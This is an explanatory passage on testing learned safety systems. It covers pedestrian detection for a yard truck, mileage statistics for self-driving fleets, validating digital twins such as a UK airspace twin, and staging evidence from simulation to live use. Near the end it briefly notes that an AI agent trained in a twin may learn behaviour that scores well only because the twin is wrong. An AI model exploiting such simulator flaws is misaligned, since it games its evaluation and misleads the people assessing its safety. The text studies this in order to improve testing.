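The combined figure of 0.653 does not show the poor result in fog. Weighting the result for each situation by how often it occurs and adding them up also gives 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the sum now reflects how little is known about the rare situations.

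The fog result comes from only 22 people. Herd and colleagues treat it as a reason to collect more data or restrict use in fog. A standard 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, so the detector probably performs worse in fog. But people in the same photograph share the same fog and camera angle, so if the 22 came from a handful of photographs, the real uncertainty is larger. The interval also shows that the value of 0.083, which depends only on the number of trials, is not a margin of error.

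With even less data, the starting assumption dominates the estimate. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and the method gives an expected rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. Mislabelled conditions also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose because a few easy cases outweighed the 22 real ones.

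Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies with every new condition, so many would have almost no data. They also count missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing a nearby one, and their method does not cover situations that nobody defined. For the yard truck, the method would mainly help decide what to test next.

### What road mileage can settle

Fleets on public roads collect far more trials than any test programme, but the outcomes differ enormously in how often they occur. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the miles needed to show that a fleet with event rate λ is safer than human drivers with rate H, at 95% confidence:

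n = λ × [1.645 / (H − λ)]²

At this distance, the fleet has roughly an even chance of passing the test. The table applies the formula to a fleet that is actually 20% safer than human drivers, using US rates for 2013.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show that a 20% safer fleet is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 28 million |
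| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 70 million |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 5 billion |

A short driving record can establish little about safety, as Google's early self-driving fleet shows. According to Kalra and Paddock, the fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes. Two caused injuries and none caused a death. Two injury crashes correspond to 154 per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 19 to 556, which includes the human rate of 77 injuries. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate was about 210 times the human rate. Trained drivers were on board to take over, so the record does not show how the cars would have performed alone.

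By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would have about 15 reported injuries over that distance. If a fleet had only 5, the 95% interval for its injury rate would be 8 to 58 per 100 million miles, entirely below the human rate, so 20 million miles can be enough to detect a large difference in injuries. The same distance provides almost no evidence about deaths, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death.

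Even where there are enough events, the comparison depends on the human benchmark. The human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles includes only reported crashes, and Kalra and Paddock give 382 as a figure that may be closer to the truth. A fleet that recorded every crash and had 250 per 100 million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers on the lower figure and 35% better on the higher one. Human crash rates also vary by type of road, so a fleet confined to city streets needs a benchmark from similar streets. Developers usually update the software as the miles accumulate, so a fleet's crash rate is an average over several versions, some of which are no longer on the road.

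## Building a digital twin and showing that it can be trusted

Testing the yard truck's whole braking chain in staged encounters would take nearly six years. A simulator could run the same number of encounters in far less time, and it could include people who step out too late for the truck to stop. But simulated results apply to the real truck only to the extent that the simulator behaves like it, so engineers have to measure how closely the two match.

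### Models, shadows and twins

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of computer model by how data move between the model and the physical system. With a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. With a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical system to the model but not back. With a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so the model's predictions can change what the physical system does. An earlier survey cited in the paper found this automatic flow back to the physical system in fewer than 10% of digital twin studies.

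Testers usually use the term more loosely, for any computer model of a particular real system that is kept up to date with that system's data. *Digital Representations in Acquisition Lifecycle Phases* (Sabile, Walton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US defence test community, places the three kinds on a continuum and describes fully synchronised twins as an aspiration for most defence systems.

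Many tests don't need a twin in the strict sense.

| Task for the yard truck (invented) | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Search for conditions in which this type of truck hits a person | Digital model |
| Estimate a failure rate by importance sampling | Digital model |
| Predict today's stopping distance for one truck with worn brakes | Digital shadow |
| Reconstruct an event from the field | Digital shadow |
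| Test a function that lowers a truck's speed limit as its brakes wear | Digital twin |

Engineers should generally choose the simplest kind of digital twin that will do the job. A return path from the twin to the physical system makes the twin part of the safety-critical system, because a wrong estimate of brake wear could let a truck drive too fast. Constant updating also makes tests hard to compare, since two runs a day apart use slightly different models. Testers can avoid this by running each set of tests on a frozen, numbered copy of the twin.

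### Building the truck's twin

The starting point is a physics model. For a truck moving at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a braking deceleration b, the stopping distance on a downhill slope s is

d = v × t + v² / [2 × (b − g × s)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the truck's top speed, with b at 2 metres per second squared, this gives the familiar 6 metres on level ground. On a 3% slope, the steepest in the truck's operational design domain, it gives 6.7 metres.

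Physics is less useful for predicting how the brakes fade when hot or how a person walks between trailers, so engineers can train a model on recorded data for those parts. If they replace the whole physics model with it, it may predict impossible motion in conditions the data don't cover. It is safer to keep the equation and train the model to correct only one term, such as b, within limits set by the grip of the tyres.

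A sensor model turns the simulated scene into what the truck's sensors would output. The camera model has to reproduce exposure, noise, glare and dirt on the lens. The laser scanner model has to reproduce errors in distance and weak reflections from dark clothing. Testers examining only the braking logic can skip the images and feed the truck simulated detections, with missed detections drawn from measured data and grouped into realistic runs of consecutive misses.

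The twin's detector, braking software and camera position must also match the versions on the truck, and each result should include the versions used. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, list version mismatches among the technical weaknesses that threaten a twin's integrity. The twin also needs the right version of its surroundings. For example, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, replay past air traffic using the airspace boundaries that applied on the day.

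### Updating the twin with measurements

Data assimilation combines the model's prediction with new measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The Kalman filter is the standard method for simple cases. In this invented example, the twin updates its estimate of the truck's braking deceleration after the first stop of the day. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a larger variance means more uncertainty.

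| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's estimate | | 2.00, variance 0.03 |
| Allow for overnight changes, such as damp | 0.03 + 0.01 | variance 0.04 |
| Measurement from the first stop | | 1.70, variance 0.01 |
| Weight given to the measurement (the gain) | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) | 0.8 |
| New estimate | 2.00 + 0.8 × (1.70 − 2.00) | 1.76 |
| New variance | (1 − 0.8) × 0.04 | 0.008 |

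The predicted stopping distance on level ground rises from 6.0 to 6.5 metres.

The filter relies on the stated variances. If the engineers had been overconfident and given the prediction a variance of 0.0004, the gain would have been about 0.04 and the worn brakes would have barely changed the twin's estimate. The filter also assumes that the measurements are right on average, so it would follow a faulty sensor that always read low.

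Frequent correction can make a poor model look accurate. A digital twin that receives a new measurement every second only has to predict one second ahead. But when it simulates an encounter between a truck and a person, it has to run without correction from the moment the person appears until the truck stops, so engineers have to validate it over that longer period.

### The validation procedure

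*Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) draws on a maturity scale for simulations that includes code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification needs to come before validation, because a coding error can cancel an error in the physics and make the simulation match reality better than it should.

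Engineers check the twin's code by running cases with known answers. For example, on level ground with constant deceleration, the truck's twin should return exactly the distance given by the formula.

**Estimate the numerical error.** A simulator advances in small time steps, which introduces an error even if the equations are right. Suppose the twin holds the speed constant during each step. The true braking distance is 4 metres, but steps of 0.1 seconds give 4.2 metres and steps of 0.05 seconds give 4.1. The error halves with the step, so engineers can extrapolate to the answer for infinitely small steps:

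2 × 4.1 − 4.2 = 4.0 metres

In a real model they don't know the true answer, but they can still halve the step and see how much the result changes.

**Compare with held-out measurements.** The measurements must come from stops that nobody used to build or tune the twin. Stopping distance varies from stop to stop, so engineers compare two distributions instead of two numbers. A suitable metric is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance by which the simulated values would have to move to match the real ones. With n values in each set, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

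W = (1/n) × Σ |real valueᵢ − simulated valueᵢ|

| Rank | Real stop (metres) | Simulated stop (metres) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The average difference is 2.2/5 = 0.44 metres. Both sets have a mean of 6.5 metres, so comparing the means would have shown no error. The twin's stops vary too little, and it does not reproduce the long stop that matters most for safety. If the engineers had set a tolerance of 0.3 metres beforehand, the twin would fail. They should also set a separate limit for the longest stops, since an average can hide a large error in them.

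Five stops can illustrate the calculation but are far too few to support a decision. Another common metric, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, is the largest gap between the shares of real and simulated values that fall below any given point. Here it is 0.4. Even with 100 stops in each set, the KS distance between two samples from the same distribution would exceed about 0.19 by chance one time in twenty.

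After the Kalman update, the truck's estimated deceleration is 1.76 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.09 m/s². To quantify the uncertainty in stopping distance, engineers run the twin with decelerations up to two standard deviations above and below that estimate. The stopping distances range from about 6.1 to 7.1 metres on level ground and reach 8.2 metres on the 3% slope. The detector is only required to report a person by the 8-metre mark, so the truck could hit someone even if the detector had reported them on time. Engineers would have to lower the speed on slopes or require detection at a greater distance.

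They then check the intervals. If the twin gives a 95% interval for each of 200 held-out stops, about 190 of the real distances should fall inside their intervals. If only 170 do, the intervals are too narrow.

**A twin needs a stated region of use.** The truck's twin might be valid for speeds up to 4 metres per second, loads up to 20 tonnes and dry or wet asphalt. Those limits can still be too broad. If the data includes heavy loads only on dry ground and wet stops only with an empty trailer, nobody has checked the twin for a heavy load in the wet. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, suggest grouping the data into clusters and drawing a tight boundary around each one. The valid region is the area inside those boundaries, and the twin can warn its users when a case falls outside it.

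### Why realistic images are not enough

The simulation-to-reality gap is hardest to measure for cameras. A detector can respond to features that people ignore, such as the camera chip's noise pattern or edges that the renderer has drawn too sharply. The fact that a rendered yard looks real to a person is therefore weak evidence that the detector will treat it like a photograph. A cruder image might predict failures better if it correctly reproduces the contrast between dark overalls and a dark trailer.

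Matching error rates don't show that the simulator can be trusted either. In a hypothetical experiment, testers stage 1,000 encounters in the yard and recreate each one in the simulator. The detector misses 20 people in the yard and 20 in the simulator.

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed in the yard** | 2 | 18 |
| **Found in the yard** | 18 | 962 |

The miss rate is 2% in both the simulator and the yard, but only two encounters fail in both. Engineers using the simulator to find weaknesses would spend most of their time on failures that do not occur in the yard, and they would overlook 18 of the 20 that do.

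Testers therefore need paired encounters that include enough failures to compare. They can save effort by starting with failures already found in either setting. Recreating the yard misses in the simulator shows how many it reproduces, and restaging simulated misses in the yard shows how many also happen there. Testers can also compare the distance at which the detector first reports each person, which gives a useful measurement for every encounter, including the 962 in which nothing went wrong.

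The same problem affects other parts of a twin. Chen and colleagues observe that developers commonly judge fast approximate models by their offline predictive accuracy rather than by what they contribute to the decisions that depend on them.

### The UK airspace twin

The best-documented recent example is a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, is developing it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI agents that give instructions to aircraft. The twin covers civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, in 32 sectors.

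Pepper and colleagues have records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records include flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds. The team adds weather data. A user selects one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When an aircraft enters a selected sector, the twin simulates its motion from then on, so the aircraft can respond to instructions the real controller never gave. The agent receives the wind forecast but not the wind the twin uses to move the aircraft. The simplest scenarios run at up to 200 times real speed.

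This is not yet a digital twin by Chen and colleagues' definition, because nothing flows back to the real airspace. Even the live one-way feed is at an early stage. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a working feature, while Keane and colleagues report that they can access the data but are still developing the ability to handle them.

**The learned trajectory generator.** Two aircraft of the same type can descend very differently, because controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or exactly how its pilots will fly it. The standard industry model, BADA, leaves this variation out. It uses an energy equation, which in simplified form is

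rate of climb ≈ (thrust − drag) × speed / weight × energy share

The last term is the fraction of the spare energy that goes into height instead of speed. BADA predicts a single descent for a given aircraft type and starting level.

The twin keeps the equation but learns some of its inputs from recorded flights. For descents, these are drag and airspeed, each as a curve that changes with height h:

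drag(h) = average curve(h) + Σ αᵢ × φᵢ(h)

The curves φᵢ describe the most common ways that real flights differ from the average, and the weights αᵢ determine how much of each curve to add. The developers fit a probability distribution to the weights for each type of aircraft. When a simulated aircraft appears, the twin draws a set of weights at random from the distribution for its type. It then solves the energy equation with the resulting curves, so the motion stays physically plausible.

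**Measured accuracy.** The published tests concentrate on descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, because descents are the hardest phase of flight to model. Keane and colleagues compared generated descents with held-out real ones. During a descent, pilots switch between two ways of setting their speed at a height called the transition.

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
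|---|---|---|
| Airspeed above the transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed below the transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent above the transition | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent below the transition | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The last row means that the simulated descent times would have to move by an average of about half a minute to match the real ones. Nobody has decided whether that is good enough; Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these distances and for now judge by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions improve on old ones. Pepper and colleagues concede that the figures are hard to interpret but say a regulator could later set thresholds for them. They also note that the generated speed curves are smoother than the real ones, so an agent trained on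 them may encounter less short-term variation than it would in real traffic.

The twin can also make a single best prediction. Over one week of traffic, its average error for descending 737-800s was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23.0 and 1,009 for BADA. Even so, if an error of 566 feet per minute lasted two minutes, the predicted height would be wrong by more than the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give the training period as July to September 2019, so some of the same flights may have been in the training data. A week from another year would be a stronger test.

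Pepper and colleagues also reproduced 31 exercises from the course for trainee controllers. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times in the college's simulator. The team gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments. Every six seconds, they measured the distance between each aircraft's position in the twin and its position in the simulator. Instructors suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft, and the average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both limits. But an average over every aircraft and run can hide a large error for one aircraft. The exercises also use a separate predictor that copies the college's simulator, so the results provide no evidence about the learned generator or real flights.

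The twin has already been useful for development. Assessors judged AI agents on it in January and August 2025, using a framework modelled on trainees' exams. A rules-based agent went from "Unsatisfactory" in all four competencies to "Satisfactory" in three.

**The assurance framework.** Keane and colleagues organise their evidence as an assurance case, with the top claim that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Accuracy means how closely the twin matches measured data. Fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything is missing. Eleven main claims fall into four groups:

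| Part of the twin | Compared with | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | 1–2 |
| Virtual environment and replay | The data from the pipeline | 3–5 |
| Trajectory predictor | The replay | 6–8 |
| AI agents using the twin | Human controllers' standards | 9–11 |

Checking each part against the one before it helps engineers find where an error started. For example, the records sometimes show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". The simulated aircraft then descends too early, so the predictor appears to be at fault. The team corrects such records by checking radar for when the real aircraft began to descend.

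The framework also shows gaps in the twin's fidelity. The twin can't yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that the twin is assured, and they describe the framework as an outline of the evidence they still have to produce. The framework doesn't cover safety, which would require stricter thresholds and a search for failures if the twin were used in live operations.

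### Reactor twins trained on a simulation

The UK team could test its learned model on real flights. The developers of NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to operators of advanced nuclear reactors, had much less real data to compare their models with. One of NAMAC's neural-network twins estimates conditions that instruments do not measure, such as the peak fuel temperature, and another predicts the effects of a proposed action.

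The training data came from a computer simulation of EBR-II, an experimental reactor. Perfect performance on held-out simulation data therefore shows only that a network can imitate the simulation. Wang and colleagues report that the developers had compared the simulation with two reactor tests, but that those tests did not cover all the conditions of interest or check the peak fuel temperature. The developers also treated the simulated data as free of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues rate both the validation and the uncertainty work as "Low".

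They still arrive at a 70% belief that NAMAC can give correct recommendations. The figure comes from their own judgement, not from measuring how often the recommendations were right. They turned each rating into a score (20% for Low, 70% for Medium, 100% for High) and took weighted averages. By their weights, the twins score only about 58%. The total reaches 70% because the calculation also includes the system's overall structure, which they assume to be adequate. Averaging also lets good work in one area make up for poor work in another. They rated the tuning of the networks "High", but tuning cannot show that the predicted fuel temperature is right.

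During operation, NAMAC checks whether the reactor's condition resembles the training data and whether events match its predictions, and it signals a shutdown if either check fails. The second check has no instrument reading for the peak fuel temperature, so it compares one twin's prediction with another twin's estimate. If both networks learned the same error from the simulation, they could agree and both be wrong.

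### Twins in Pentagon testing

In US defence, part of the difficulty is policy. The *Publications* page of DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists a July 2022 report on digital twins, agile verification and virtualisation. More than three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that most Pentagon test policy still did not fully reflect the use of twins. The gaps were largest in the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO wants testers to have access to the twins that contractors build. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. The audit does not assess the wider reform of weapons buying that the Secretary of Defense ordered in November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft for comment.

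According to DOT&E, the Joint Simulation Environment made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could present dense enemy defences that testers could not recreate in open air. The results informed the decision to begin full-rate production. However, the simulation is hard to validate because nobody can stage the full scenario for comparison. Testers have to validate the parts they can measure, such as one aircraft against one radar, and then argue that the parts interact correctly.

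### A twin that itself needs assurance

Engineers who use a twin with learned components to test another learned component have to assure both. Lam and colleagues point out that machine learning makes a twin harder to verify, and that a twin that keeps learning can change unexpectedly without anyone noticing. The UK twin has a second learned element, a language model that writes some of its traffic scenarios. After the developers told GPT-5 about its errors, it met their benchmarks for following a prompt, but Keane and colleagues treat the realism of the resulting traffic as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

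This chain of validation has to end in measurements of the physical system, because any model used to validate the twin would itself need validating. Testers can collect only a limited number of those measurements. Suppose they stage 3,000 encounters with the yard truck, recreate each one in the twin, and find that the two always agree on whether the truck stops in time. By the zero-failure rule, the twin could still be wrong in almost 1 encounter in 1,000. That is about 100 times the braking chain's budget of 1 in 100,000, so even a million simulated encounters without a strike would not show that the truck meets its budget.

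How much this matters depends on how engineers use the twin. If they use it to find dangerous situations and then restage them in the yard, a false alarm wastes some time, and a missed situation leaves them no worse off, provided they don't treat the search as complete. If they want the twin to replace live tests, they need a further argument, for instance that its physics tends to overestimate stopping distances. The decision about how much credit to give simulated results belongs in the plan for moving from simulation to live trials.

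Pepper and colleagues ask whether a twin and the agent trained in it should be assured separately or together. Keane and colleagues assume that separate assurance is possible, but warn that the two could interact in ways that tests of each part would not reveal. The warning deserves to be taken seriously because the recorded flights show how aircraft respond to human controllers, and an agent may give different instructions that move aircraft into conditions where nobody has checked the twin. Training makes this worse because it rewards any behaviour that scores well in the twin, even if it does so only because the twin is wrong. Testers should therefore collect the situations that the trained agent creates and check the twin again in them.

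When a twin updates itself from live data, any comparison with measurements applies to the version that existed before the latest update. Keane and colleagues discuss extrapolating the twin's present accuracy from its past accuracy, but the extrapolation method would then need assurance as well. Developers can avoid this problem by producing test evidence only with frozen versions of the twin that they have already validated.

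## Staging the evidence from simulation to live use

A truck that stops in time in simulation may still fail to do so in a real yard, but it would be too dangerous to start by testing it around people. Developers therefore gather evidence in stages. They start with recordings and simulation, move on to trials with real machinery, and only then let the system act near people. Each stage exposes the system to more real conditions, and the results so far must justify the added risk.

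### The seven stages

Developers begin by running the detector on recorded data. Once someone has labelled the recordings, this takes little more than computer time. It shows which people the detector misses, but not what would happen after braking, because braking can't change a recording.

In closed-loop simulation, the truck's braking changes the next image that the detector receives, so testers can find failures that arise from the interaction between braking and detection. For example, braking might dip the truck's nose so that the detector loses the person and the truck releases its brakes. Most of the effort goes into building and validating the digital twin, after which each extra run takes little effort.

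Next, engineers connect the truck's real computer, and perhaps its brakes, to the simulated world. This can expose delays, dropped frames and differences in arithmetic. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by several US universities for the Pentagon's operational test office, notes that compressing a model or converting it for another platform can slow it down. It adds that traditional tests have difficulty finding such faults. If the yard truck's total delay rose from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, its stopping distance would rise from 6 to 7.2 metres. Real hardware runs in real time, so one test rig would need 35 days to run 100,000 encounters of 30 seconds each.

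On a closed track, the complete truck brakes for dummies in real light and weather. At ten minutes each, 500 encounters take about 83 hours, and the track and crew cost money. Track tests can reveal errors in the twin's model of the camera, tyres or brakes, but only in situations that testers think to stage.

Shadow operation helps with situations that engineers didn't anticipate. The system runs on trucks with human drivers, and the trucks record its brake commands but don't carry them out. A fleet of 100 trucks would record about 4,000 encounters a year, along with any needless brake commands. The operator has to equip the trucks and pay people to review the recordings. But the human drivers still control the trucks. If drivers slow down early for people, the detector may never be tested in the situations that an automated truck would create.

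In restricted use, the truck acts on its own decisions, perhaps by day, in one yard, at 2 metres per second, with a supervisor who can stop it. At that speed it needs only 2 metres to stop. This stage can show how people respond to the truck, such as whether they start walking in front of it because they expect it to stop. Supervision is expensive, and a failure could now injure someone.

Engineers widen use by removing the restrictions, preferably one at a time so that they can tell which change caused a new problem. Very rare failures may appear only at this stage, when they do the most harm.

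The truck can enter a stage only after it has met the previous stage's exit criteria and any extra conditions. The criteria below are invented.

| Stage | Also needed to enter | Needed to leave | What sends the programme back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Frozen detector, independent test data | Miss rate within budget in every condition | Too many misses in one condition: collect data or narrow the domain |
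| Closed-loop simulation | Twin validated for these conditions | No unexplained strike in a planned search | A strike: change the detector, brakes or speed limit |
| Real hardware, simulated world | Final computer and software | Same decisions as in simulation, delay of at most 0.5 seconds | Longer delays: repeat the simulations with the measured values |
| Closed track | Written predictions from the twin | Results within the predicted ranges, no misses in hard cases | A wrong prediction: revalidate the twin |
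| Shadow operation | A separate way to find missed people | Encounter rate as assumed, every disagreement with a driver explained | More encounters than assumed: recalculate the failure budget |
| Restricted use | Independent approval, tested emergency stop | Six months with no missed person | A missed person, even if the scanner stops the truck: return to recorded data |
| Wider use | Track results for each restriction removed | No exit: monitoring continues | New version, new site or drift: return to the earliest stage affected |

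On the track, a wrong prediction sends the programme back even if the truck stopped in time. The rule is strict because the later stages are too small to measure the failure rate directly. Ten trucks in restricted use would have about 400 encounters a year. A truck that hit people ten times as often as its budget allows would have a 96% chance of hitting no one in that year. The later stages can still check the assumptions behind the earlier evidence.

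The emergency stop needs its own tests before anyone relies on it. In one case study, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center examined chains of events in which a drone could fail to disengage its AI control safely during jamming, sensor deception or a loss of communications. It proposed using these chains to choose the starting conditions for tests.

After a change, developers have to decide which stage of testing to return to. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), which covers the first year of the same research, allows for programmes to return to system testing without first repeating extensive tests of the model. That makes sense if engineers have only replaced the truck's brake pads, but it would be a poor choice after retraining, because tests on recorded data are the cheapest way to find out whether the new detector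 has become worse at something.

A hardware change can also invalidate evidence about the learned component. The centre's researchers built a virtual optical sensor from a lens, a camera and a learned detector. They simulated damaged pixels, lower brightness, and doubled and halved resolution, and found that these changes to the physical parts affected the detector's performance. They had not calibrated the testbed against a real sensor, so it can't show how large the effect would be on the truck. But if the truck gets a new camera, it should go back to testing on recorded data, even if the network's weights haven't changed.

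### Carrying evidence forward with a discount

Developers can build on what they learned at earlier stages. In the Bayesian approach that the Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes, analysts use the conclusions from one stage as the starting point for the next. They give the earlier results less weight if the system or its environment has changed.

One common method multiplies the earlier counts by a weight w between 0 and 1:

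counted encounters = new encounters + w × earlier encounters

It treats earlier misses in the same way. Suppose the yard truck's detector found all the people in 2,000 track encounters, and the developers then retrained it. The table shows how many new encounters without a miss would support the 1-in-1,000 limit at 95% confidence, assuming every miss rate was equally likely at the outset.

| Weight on the earlier results | They count as | New encounters needed |
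|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 994 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,994 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2,794 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,994 |

Too high a weight makes it easier for a worse detector to pass. If retraining had raised the miss rate to 1 in 500, twice the limit, the new detector would have a 14% chance of getting through 994 encounters without a miss, compared with about 0.25% for 2,994 encounters.

Choosing the weight is largely a matter of judgement. The centre's researchers compared several Bayesian methods for combining developmental and operational test data on the reliability of Stryker armoured vehicles. Combining the data helped, but they stressed that analysts can defend the result only if they can justify their assumptions.

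Another of the centre's experiments suggests how to find out which changes matter. The researchers trained 31 small detectors to find aircraft in overhead images, each time leaving out the training images that shared one value of a recorded factor, such as those from one season. They kept the training sets the same size so that the amount of data wouldn't affect the comparison. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day significantly affected all three measures of performance. Season affected only recall, and a randomly generated control factor had no significant effect. If the truck's developers ran a similar experiment and found that the hour mattered, they would have a reason to give daytime results little weight when assessing the truck's performance at night. However, covering combinations of many factors would require training an unmanageable number of detectors.

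Discounting each simulated encounter by a fixed percentage doesn't work, because developers can offset the discount by running more simulations. A million simulated encounters weighted at 1% would count as 10,000 real ones, more than three times what the detector needs, and the truck would pass without any real trials. Analysts should instead cap the number of real encounters that simulation can replace, however many simulations developers run.

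That maximum should depend on how well testers have checked the twin. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) recommends a measure such as the Model Validation Level, a score from 0 to 9 based on how closely the model matches a reference, how authoritative the reference is, and how much of the intended use the data cover. The score can't exceed the authority of the reference, so a model that has only been compared with another model shouldn't earn much credit. For example, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's model of a hypersonic glide vehicle reproduced a published model's results, but the researchers had no flight data for comparison.

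### What paired trials can save

In a paired trial, testers run the same case in the twin and in reality. The real detector can miss a person only if the twin's detector also misses them or the two disagree, so

real miss rate ≤ twin's miss rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose testers run 500 paired encounters with the yard truck and find no disagreement. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is

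1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the detector's budget of 0.1%. More simulations reduce only the twin's miss rate, so the total can never fall below 0.6%. With 10,000 simulated encounters and no misses, it is about 0.63%, and with a million it is 0.60%.

Pass-or-fail pairing therefore doesn't reduce the number of real encounters needed. If the real detector found everyone in those 500 encounters, the testers could have claimed the same 0.6% without a twin. To show that the rate of disagreement is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 pairs, which requires as many real encounters as a direct test.

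Testers learn more from each pair if they compare the distances at which the detector first reports the person. Suppose that in 500 ordinary pairs, the truck gets an average of 0.5 metres closer in reality than in the twin before the detector reports the person, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the differences are normally distributed, testers can estimate the chance that the real report will come after the 8-metre mark.

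| Distance at first report in the twin | Extra approach that would cause a miss | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 4 metres | 0.02% |
| 11 metres | 3 metres | 0.6% |
| 10 metres | 2 metres | 7% |

These estimates show where the real trials would be most useful. Suppose the twin's detector reports people from at least 12 metres away in 95% of encounters. For the other 5%, the developers lower the truck's speed limit so that a later report is still early enough. They then stage another 500 real encounters, all from that 5%, and the detector reports everyone in time. The overall miss rate would be about

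0.95 × 0.023% + 0.05 × 0.6% ≈ 0.05%

This is half the budget, after 1,000 real encounters instead of 2,995.

The saving depends heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. A miss at 12 metres requires a difference 3.5 standard deviations above the average, but 500 pairs would be expected to contain less than one difference even 3 standard deviations above it, so the data can't confirm the distribution's shape that far above the average. Without an assumption about that shape, the same average and standard deviation guarantee only that the probability of a miss is below about 7.5%.

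The twin may also omit conditions that make the real detector fail. If a kind of glare that the twin doesn't reproduce made the detector miss everyone in 1 encounter in 500, the misses from glare alone would be twice the budget. A random set of 500 pairs would have a 37% chance of containing no such encounter. Testers should therefore choose some real trials at random instead of aiming every trial at cases that the twin predicts will be hard.

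Testers can also choose trials as results come in, starting with a few widely spaced conditions and adding more where the system's errors are largest or its responses vary most. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends this for electronic-warfare systems that use machine learning, because a typical test campaign lasts only a few weeks and provides a couple of thousand runs.

### Testing as a continuum in US defence

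In US defence programmes, the contractor traditionally tests a system first, then developmental testers check it against its requirements, and finally operational testers assess how well it performs realistic missions. Collins and Senechal, who led developmental testing policy at the Pentagon and testing at Naval Air Systems Command, argue that this sequence introduces realistic missions too late. By the time testers discover a serious problem, the programme often has no time or money left to fix it. Programmes then often cut the system's capabilities to deliver it on time.

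Their alternative, test and evaluation as a continuum, begins during design and continues after the system enters service. Before a programme formally starts, its engineers and testers agree on a single evaluation framework that lists the decisions ahead and the evidence needed for each. They update the framework as results arrive. Early tests use the missions and conditions that operational testers will use later, so designers can learn about weaknesses while they are still inexpensive to correct.

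The approach relies on shared digital models, staff who can use them, and a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. Collins and Senechal still want live tests to measure important aspects of performance and to validate the models.

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, also called for continuous testing that extends into training and operations. Neither proposal for reorganising the work is evidence that continuous testing finds more faults.

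*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how testers might combine evidence from different stages. Its example system finds people and vehicles in drone video, follows each one, and plots its path on a map. For people, the researchers used the original video and two blurred versions as three levels of fidelity. For vehicles, they used two drones with cameras of different quality. They also compared video-game scenes with footage from a war.

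A map of the detector's errors showed that most were near the edges of the frame. Seif and colleagues suggest that contractors who can't share their training data could at least share summaries like this map. A government tester could then place more targets near the edges.

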